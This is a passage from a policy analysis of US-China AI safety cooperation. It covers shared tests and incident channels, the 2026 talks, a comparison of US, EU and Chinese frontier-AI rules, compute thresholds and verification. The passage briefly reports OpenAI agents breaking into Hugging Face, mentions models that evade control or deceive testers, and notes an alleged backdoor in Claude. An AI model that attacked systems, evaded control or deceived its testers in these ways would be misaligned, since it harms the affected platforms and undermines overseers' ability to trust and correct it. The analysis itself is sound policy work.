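Protocols carry less risk of a leak because they record what both sides already know. Besides incident definitions, the paper suggests common rules for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies could follow the same rules while keeping the details of their own security private.

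The verdicts on infrastructure and evaluation each cover very different kinds of work. The British testing software Inspect is already public and Chinese testers already use it, so sharing it adds no risk. A shared computing cluster is riskier, because a partner could use it to train a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues consider a test for false or biased content less sensitive than one for hacking. But the United States and China would struggle to agree on a content test, because they judge political answers by opposing criteria. They would do better to start with research on test methods, such as how to tell whether a model has memorised the questions.

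Bucknall and colleagues assess the dangers of cooperation but leave the benefits to later work. A government that used their criteria alone might therefore share only things that hardly matter. An incident form, for example, is safe to share partly because it contains so little information. An exchange about biological weapons tests would be more dangerous but could prevent much more harm.

### How a test can help build what it measures

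Evaluations are the hardest case because a developer can use a test for a dangerous capability to improve that capability. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model by slightly different methods, and their skill at a dangerous task follows a bell curve. An accurate test lets the developer pick the best of the ten instead of picking blindly and expecting average skill. The best version will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 94 percent of the versions the developer could have trained. The developer can then repeat the process starting from that version.

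If the test revealed only whether each version was above average, the expected gain per round would fall to about 0.8 standard deviations. A pass-or-fail result therefore helps a rival less than a detailed score.

Testers also try to get the best possible performance out of a model, because a determined attacker would do the same. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which raised models' scores on many tasks and has since been built into some developers' products. Someone who wants the capability can use such a method as easily as someone who wants to measure it. Test questions can also show which parts of a task experts consider hardest.

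How much this matters depends on what the rival already knows. China has its own biologists and hackers, who could write a weapons test without American help. The bigger dangers are probably that a shared test would leak to a terrorist group, or that a clever way of drawing out a model's abilities would strengthen Chinese models generally. Governments could reduce both dangers by exchanging a test's design but not its questions, as SC 42 could also do. Early experiments suggest that testers can run an evaluation in a secure environment without revealing its contents.

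Sheehan's rule is to favour sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability. For example, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody measures safety and capability on the same scale. A 2 percent gain in hacking skill is also much more worrying than a 2 percent gain in translation.

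### What American and Chinese documents have in common

A safe subject is useful only if both sides are interested in it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for subjects that both countries already treat in similar ways. They read 44 documents in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, draft laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models.

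The researchers read each document line by line and labelled passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI, which gave them 430 quotations. Two authors separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, then discussed where their judgements differed. The researchers didn't formally measure how consistently they had labelled the passages, so the results depend a good deal on their judgement.

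| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing outside groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot projects |

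China and the United States agree most on subjects that few people would oppose. When discussing dangerous capabilities, both mentioned chemical and biological weapons but approached them differently. CAICT's safety benchmark put hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order focused on how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. If the two governments agreed to test for chemical weapons risk, one might therefore check whether a model refuses a question, while the other might measure how much the model helps a weapon-maker.

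Siddiqui and colleagues recommend a different forum for each group of subjects. Governments would discuss tests for national security risks and ways to keep advanced AI from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies would handle ordinary product safety, and unofficial expert dialogues would cover newer ideas, such as computing thresholds. The paper also suggests including Chinese companies in the industry's work on labelling AI-generated content. Its first recommendation is for governments to discuss evaluations, yet the other paper, of which Saad Siddiqui was also a lead author, describes evaluations as one of the harder subjects. The two papers measure different things, and the subjects most worth discussing may also be the riskiest.

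The findings are also dated. The researchers collected their documents in April 2024, before TC260 published any version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that President Trump later revoked. A new study would probably find more agreement on hacking, which both governments now treat as a serious danger. It might find less agreement on bias, since Trump told NIST in his AI Action Plan to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its risk framework.

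### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments held one official dialogue on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next opportunity came when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

In Beijing in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Some reports overstated this as a signed AI pact. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology issues, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang saw no major breakthrough on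 science and technology. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and credited the meeting with moving AI into a more practical framework for strategic dialogue.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The two sides kept chip controls out of the talks, and Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026).

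China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue, though it was only the first under Trump. On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) takes this as an early sign that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy don't fully match.

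*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. However, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). The announcement is firmer than a remark to journalists, but it is one government's account of what both accepted.

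Trump and Xi also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so a reader who doesn't know this could easily think the talks were about machines far cleverer than people. Sharing a name is also the least demanding kind of borrowing, since it doesn't oblige anyone to run a test.

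In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

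A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was clearer. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, and an officer could tell whether that rule applied. It is much harder to tell whether the new AI channel would have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents attacked the platform. Hugging Face also hosts Chinese models, but it is a private platform, the agents were American, and the attack threatened no military system. Bucknall and colleagues recommend settling these points in advance, including which incidents count, how serious they must be, and who receives what information.

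The channel also depends on domestic rules, because a government can't pass on an incident that a laboratory has hidden from its regulator. It also requires the other government to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One official's remark is weaker evidence than a signed text.

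*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement was firmer, because both governments published it, but narrower, because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the Trump-Xi understanding, keeping humans "involved" in military decisions could mean having them approve every strike or only the general orders. Neither reading would require a developer to test a civilian model. The planned exchange on testing could matter more for ordinary AI safety, but it isn't clear from public accounts of Shenzhen whether officials shared any methods.

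### Safety in parallel

Sheehan set out a modest aim for these talks in July, two months before they began. Under "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces AI risks whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. The two then exchange warnings about new threats and ways to detect and reduce them. The United States has more experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, and China has more in the routine work of registering and regulating models. If sharing technical details looks too risky, officials can discuss their general approach instead.

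Sheehan also wants each side to see how seriously the other takes these dangers. American officials can't simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to be testing for a risk, but they can often find out whether anyone has studied it by asking detailed questions. Without contact, leaders in both countries are likely to assume the other side has abandoned safety to win the race.

A small model shows which measures this approach can achieve. Suppose that a safety measure, such as delaying a release for testing, gives a country a benefit *b* and costs it *c*. The other country gains *s*, because accidents can cross borders. A country that adopts the measure alone also falls behind, which costs it *k* and gives its rival an advantage *g*. The American result in each case is:

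| | China adopts | China doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **US adopts** | *b* + *s* − *c* | *b* − *c* − *k* |
| **US doesn't adopt** | *s* + *g* | 0 |

If *b* − *c* is greater than both *k* and *g*, the United States should adopt the measure whatever China does. Protecting models from theft is probably an example, since a country loses little ground to its rival by doing so. Sharing helps here by lowering *c*, as free testing software does, or by convincing officials that *b* is larger than they thought.

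Holding back a leading model is harder. Let *b* = 3, *c* = 1, *s* = 2, *k* = 5 and *g* = 5. If both countries adopt the measure, each gets 4, compared with 0 if neither does. But the United States would get −3 by acting alone and 7 by cheating while China complied, so it does better to refuse whether or not China complies. Learning that China takes the risk seriously wouldn't change this.

Now suppose that the gain from getting ahead is much smaller than the loss from falling behind, so that *g* is only 1. The United States would then get 4 by matching China and 3 by cheating. It would adopt the measure if it were confident that China had, and better information could be enough to persuade it. The case for safety in parallel is therefore much stronger if leaders mainly fear losing the race than if they hope to win it decisively.

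#### Sceptics of talking

Some American critics say Beijing used earlier talks to gather information and gave little in return. They can point to China's record in nuclear energy. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China built its nuclear industry in considerable part by systematically acquiring foreign technology, and that Chinese officials put expansion ahead of safety. Chinese commentators are also suspicious, saying Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

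Outsiders can't easily check the charge about earlier talks because neither government published a full record of the Geneva meeting. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, and the Chinese government complained about American restrictions in its public account. That looks more like ordinary diplomacy than a search for technical secrets, though the diplomats could still have gathered technical information.

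Chinese specialists can already read much American work without attending a meeting. American laboratories publish far more about their safety tests than most Chinese ones, so American officials might learn more than their Chinese counterparts from a general exchange about who tests what. The critics have a stronger case against sharing unpublished test questions or ways to draw out a model's full abilities, but Sheehan's approach allows officials to leave those out.

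Sheehan shares the critics' worry that China might offer safety measures in return for looser chip controls. Sheehan argues that half-hearted concessions would achieve little and that the United States should walk away if China wants only a bargain. Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests in September. The decision to keep chip controls out of Bessent's talks with He matched Sheehan's advice on this point, though the advice may not have influenced it.

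#### The case for binding limits

Others think governments should do more than act in parallel. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that no company or nation could manage AI alone. He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. In April, the IDAIS scientists had also asked for a legal compact. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford such extensive testing and verification, which gives Anthropic a commercial interest in the proposal.

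The ban would add little by itself, because the United States and China already belong to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids such weapons however they are designed. The convention has no system for checking compliance, so the verification in Amodei's second step would be the main change.

Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, treats them as a bonus, and accepts that parallel action may not be enough. The model suggests that parallel action would fall short when a country promises to hold back a leading AI model, because the promise is worth little if the other side can cheat unnoticed. Both camps therefore have a reason to support research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rank among the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. Public accounts of the 2026 dialogue mention testing, incident alerts and human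 control, but not verification.

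## Do the rules add up to a common safety floor?

The 2026 talks have produced no requirements for developers. If the United States, the EU and China already share a safety floor, it must be in their existing rules, and finding it means comparing those rules clause by clause.

### The two American texts

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. Its main federal text is the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability, which determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If a developer takes part, the government gets access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, who may get it before the public does. The order doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of control or labels.

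The White House would not disclose who had seen its finished AI framework, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers and whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments. If companies may not, the American framework would make it harder for British or European institutes to test the same models.

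California's law, SB 53, is much more demanding. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, by helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or crime autonomously, or evading control. Developers choose their own tests. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

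Congress could weaken California's law. A bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Clause by clause

In the table, "binding" means a law or mandatory standard requires the measure, even if the developer chooses the method. "Voluntary" means an official text recommends the measure or invites companies to take part. The California numbers refer to the state's Business and Professions Code, and the Chinese ones mostly to versions 1.0 and 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework.

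| Measure | US executive order | California's SB 53 | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for CBRN misuse | Absent | Binding, § 22757.12(a)(2) | Binding, AI Act Art. 55(1)(a) | Voluntary, 1.0, clause 6.1(g) |
| Testing for cyber misuse | Voluntary, sec. 3(a)–(b) | Binding, § 22757.12(a)(2) | Binding, Art. 55(1)(a) | Voluntary, 1.0, clause 6.1(g) |
| Testing for loss of control | Absent | Binding, § 22757.12(a)(2) and (10) | Binding, Art. 55(1)(a) | Voluntary, 1.0, clause 6.1(g); risk named in 3.0, clause 2.1.1(d) |
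| Compute or capability threshold | Voluntary, classified hacking test, sec. 3(a) | Binding, 10²⁶ operations, § 22757.11 | Binding, 10²⁵ operations, Art. 51(2) | Voluntary, no figure, 1.0, clause 5.1 |
| Incident reporting | Absent | Binding, § 22757.13 | Binding, Art. 55(1)(c) | Voluntary, 1.0, clause 6.2(h) |
| Security of model weights | Absent | Binding, § 22757.12(a)(7) | Binding, Art. 55(1)(d) | Voluntary, 1.0, clause 6.1(c) |
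| Content labelling | Absent | Absent | Binding, Art. 50(2) | Binding, GB 45438 |
| Outside testing | Voluntary, sec. 3(b)(ii) | Absent; developers need only describe their use of outsiders, § 22757.12(a)(5) | Voluntary, code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary, assessment system proposed in 2.0 |

The common floor consists of the measures that appear in all three jurisdictions, each at the weakest strength found in any of them. If only the executive order counts for the United States, the floor has three measures, all voluntary: testing for hacking ability, a threshold of some kind, and outside testing. If California's law counts too, the floor has seven measures, still all voluntary because the Chinese texts on them are recommendations. Either way, the three jurisdictions share no binding requirement to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

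Labelling could become the exception. A separate California law, SB 942, was due to require hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio from August 2026. If that law is counted, all three places would have a binding labelling rule, though the American one would cover only part of the country's market. The most widely shared legal duty would then concern fake media, a real problem but a much smaller one than a pathogen.

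Some of the marks are generous to China. Clause 6.1(g) of TC260's first framework advises developers to run regular safety tests covering "all kinds of application scenarios". It doesn't tell them to test for weapons knowledge, and a stricter reader would mark the first and third rows absent. China does have related binding duties. Since November 2025, companies that run computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within hours. This requirement would cover a break-in at an AI company, but probably not a model that deceives its testers.

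The table also understates American practice. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have also agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models. If the table counted agreements between agencies and companies as rules, its federal column would include a voluntary CBRN test. But CAISI can't stop a release, and a company can withdraw from its agreement.

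American developers that sell in Europe must already follow the EU's binding rules, so a common safety floor would matter most for models they keep out of Europe.

### Drawing the line by computing power

Two of the four columns use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, to decide which developers the rules cover. For most language models a good estimate is:

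*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of text), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, while California's law wouldn't apply to it. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

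Legislators like to regulate by compute because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", since training requires large numbers of chips from a few suppliers. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, but the relation is loose, so researchers generally recommend compute only as a first filter, followed by tests.

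As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold misses more capable models. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today could then be matched in three years with 2.5 × 10²⁵, which falls below California's threshold but not the EU's. Two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want thresholds reviewed as often as every couple of months. Chinese developers have fewer chips and so more reason to find such savings, which means their models would tend to reach a fixed threshold later than American models of similar ability.

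The claim that the United States and China already agree on a compute threshold deserves some care. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that TC260's framework has a special tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations, but it doesn't cite a version or clause of the framework.

The Chinese texts don't support this. Version 1.0's registration threshold has no number. Sheehan and Singer list the three factors behind version 2.0's risk levels, and training compute isn't one of them. The factor called "scale" refers to how widely people use a system. Clause 1.2 of TC260's version 3.0 repeats the three factors, and that version came out two months after the article, so it can't have been the source. TC260 has also been drafting a formal classification standard, but China Briefing describes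 it as a draft for grading the security of AI applications, which is different from grading training runs.

GCSP is more reliable on other places. It gives 10²⁶ operations as a reference point in South Korea's rules and says that the American draft bill aims for a comparable threshold. It also reports a proposal for an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, combined with evidence that a model goes well beyond earlier ones. Scholefield and colleagues report that some proposals for AI treaties start as low as 10²¹, so the proposals differ by a factor of up to a million.

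### Why the less careful developer matters most

A floor does nothing to a company that already exceeds it. An invented example shows why it can still be worth having.

Suppose that two developers could each cause a serious accident affecting everyone. The careful one has a 2 percent chance of doing so in any year and the careless one a 10 percent chance. Assume that the risks are independent, meaning that an accident at one company makes an accident at the other neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one accident in a year is:

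1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 0.118, or 11.8 percent

| Change | Careful developer | Careless developer | Joint risk in a year | Joint risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 11.8% | 72% |
| A floor cuts the worse risk | 2% | 4% | 5.9% | 46% |
| The careful developer improves | 1% | 10% | 10.9% | 68% |

Halving the smaller risk barely reduces the joint risk, which would still be 10 percent even if the careful developer became perfectly safe. Cutting one percentage point of risk at either developer lowers the joint risk by nearly the same amount, but the careless developer has many more points to cut and probably has easier ways to cut them.

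Independence is a strong assumption, because both companies might use the same flawed safety method, or one might copy the other's model. The joint risk ranges from 10 percent, if the careful developer has accidents only in years when the careless one does too, to 12 percent, if they never have accidents in the same year. The floor lowers that range to between 4 and 6 percent, while improving the careful developer lowers it only to between 10 and 11 percent. The floor therefore reduces the joint risk more, however the two developers' risks are related.

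Shared testing methods can make it more likely that both companies fail at once. If their accidents are independent, both fail in the same year only 0.2 percent of the time, but that could rise to as much as 2 percent if they rely on one test with one blind spot. This is a reason for countries to share a minimum requirement but keep some variety in how they test.

A safety floor loses much of its benefit if it is voluntary. If the careless developer has a 30 percent chance of following the rule, the expected joint risk is about 10 percent a year. Companies that neglect safety are also probably the least likely to volunteer.

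### Rules that governments want anyway

Supporters of diffusion can accept all this and still argue that copying will raise the floor. They rely on the same idea as Sheehan's "safety in parallel", that a government can adopt a rule to protect its own citizens, companies or secrets without trusting its rival. Having foreign texts to copy makes it easier for a government to act alone.

The table offers some support for a common safety floor. China and the EU both made labelling compulsory for domestic reasons. The Trump administration dislikes AI regulation, but it set up a hacking test once models threatened American networks. American developers can also use much of the same paperwork for SB 53 and the EU code, since METR's sample framework combines provisions from both. Another METR sample lists four risks to test for: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A Chinese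 drafter could use that list without coordinating with the US government.

Securing model weights is probably the most promising next step, since a theft costs a country's own companies money and gives the rival a capability. Chinese developers often publish their weights, but a rule could still protect a model until its release. California's rule, for example, covers only unreleased weights.

Incident reporting is another candidate for a common floor. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), who works at Tsinghua University, sees room for China and the United States to converge on evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, and incident reports, even while they compete. Xiao writes that a Chinese open model from Z.ai reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face. The domestic benefit is reason enough to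 require incident reports, because a regulator that learns about failures at home can prevent the next one there.

Countries have less self-interested reason to adopt rules that would stop a company from releasing its best model, because each may gain if only its rival adopts them.

### Competition and weak enforcement

The first objection is that rivals have a reason to adopt strict rules and then enforce them lightly. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

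*e* × *F* > *C*

A developer saves money by obeying a rule when obeying costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that proper testing would delay a release by two weeks and cost the developer $40 million. The AI Act allows fines on model developers of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which is $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion. Such a company should obey if it sees more than about a 4 percent chance of the full fine. Under SB 53, the fine for a single violation is at most $1 million, so paying it would be cheaper than delaying the release even if the fine were certain.

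Foreign readers can find *F* in the statute, but they can't easily see *e*. A government that wants its companies to move fast can lower *e* without changing the statute, for example by giving the regulator few staff or accepting thin reports. CSET's doubts about the enforcement of GB/T 45654 concern *e*.

Chinese leaders have acknowledged the problem. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI, an American research institute, compiled this collection of official statements to show that China wants to coordinate, so it had little reason to include contrary evidence. Sheehan and Singer judged later that year that China still gave development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

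A weakly enforced law is still better than no law, for two reasons. A company that breaks a rule risks more than a fine. If it hides a failure, it can lose customers and staff, and injured people can sue. Enforcement can also tighten quickly after an accident if the rule and the regulator already exist. Even so, the law may not provide a real safety floor until after a disaster.

Competition matters less where the danger falls mainly on the country that tolerates it. A government that lets its developers release strong hacking tools exposes its own hospitals and banks. This probably explains why both governments have acted faster on hacking than on loss of control, where officials are less sure that the danger is real.

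### The same words for different duties

Rules with the same name can differ between countries even when they are honestly enforced. California and the EU both require incident reports, and GCSP cites theft of model weights as something that Californian developers must report. But SB 53 requires this only if the theft results in death or injury. The EU code asks signatories to report a serious breach, including a theft of weights, within five days. If spies copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, a developer that had signed the code would have to report the theft to the EU but not to California.

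The Chinese text differs again. GCSP writes that China's frameworks "require rapid reporting of serious incidents", but clause 6.2(h) of version 1.0 says that service providers "should promptly report" them, with no deadline or penalty. A New York state law sets a limit of about 72 hours. A survey of headings would show incident reporting in all of these places, but not these differences.

"Outside testing" covers an even wider range. In the American order it means a secret government test of hacking ability. In the EU code it means testing by qualified evaluators independent of the developer, with exceptions, such as when a signatory searches and can't find any. Version 2.0 of China's framework called for a safety assessment system but didn't settle who would have the power to demand a model.

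Neither government has put the people who understand the tests in charge of the decisions, a problem the Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". CAISI can evaluate models but has no power over their release, and Beijing has no evaluator of frontier risks with clear authority. A country can therefore copy another's rule and still have nobody able to carry it out.

Defenders of diffusion reply that vague language often comes before binding rules, as it did with China's labelling rules. It also gives officials a mandate to hire testers and gives critics something to quote. But labels are easy to add, and the Chinese government wanted them for its own reasons. Binding tests for weapons risks are less certain to follow, since TC260 left its earlier clause on long-term risks out of GB/T 45654.

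### What inspectors could and couldn't see

The last objection is that neither side can check the other. Suspicion already affects ordinary products. Xiao reports that Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude internally after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in the model, and that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Each government might dismiss the other's safety findings as attempts to gain an advantage. The US may also publish fewer findings, because in June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports, according to the Asia Society.

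Countries will keep following rules they adopted from self-interest even if nobody checks compliance, which is the great advantage of such rules. Checks are needed for rules that a country would abandon if its rival cheated, and how much an inspector could learn depends on the rule.

| Claim by a government or developer | What an inspection could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | The chips and electricity in use at known sites | A run at a secret site, or on chips rented abroad |
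| The developer tested this model before release | Dated records, and whether a second run gives the same result | A poor test, or bad results that the developer threw away |
| The model can't help a novice make a weapon | Its performance on agreed tasks | Abilities that the testers failed to draw out |
| The weights are secure | Which protections exist, and whether a mock attack defeats them | A copy that a spy has already taken |

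Large training runs are the easiest to detect. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore occupy about 32,000 such chips for three months and draw tens of megawatts, enough for inspectors to notice. Over the same period, a run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 3,200 chips, and a run of 10²⁴ about 320, which would fit in a single large room. Newer chips reduce these numbers. Lower thresholds cover more of the dangerous models but are harder to verify.

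A compute inspection also wouldn't show what a model does. It could confirm that a country had kept its models below an agreed size, but a smaller model trained on virology data might be more dangerous than a larger one trained on poetry. Developers would therefore have to test their models for dangers as well. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had followed an agreed testing procedure, but not that the procedure had found every danger.

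Imperfect verification can still deter cheating. Take the earlier example of two countries that might hold back a leading model, in which each gets 4 if both comply, a country that cheats successfully gets 7, and each gets 0 if neither complies. Suppose that inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, and that the other country then drops the measure too, leaving both with 0. Cheating is worth 7 × (1 − *d*) on average, which is less than the 4 from complying once *d* exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percent. This assumes that inspectors catch the cheating before the country benefits from it, which is doubtful for a model that its developer can copy or put to work within hours.

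Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to check from abroad. Foreign testers can't question them, and a foreign government may not know that they exist. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The federal order has no such requirement, and GB/T 45654 covers only services offered to the public. Beijing could easily copy the Californian clause, and would have its own reasons to want the summaries, but Washington couldn't tell whether Chinese laboratories wrote them honestly.
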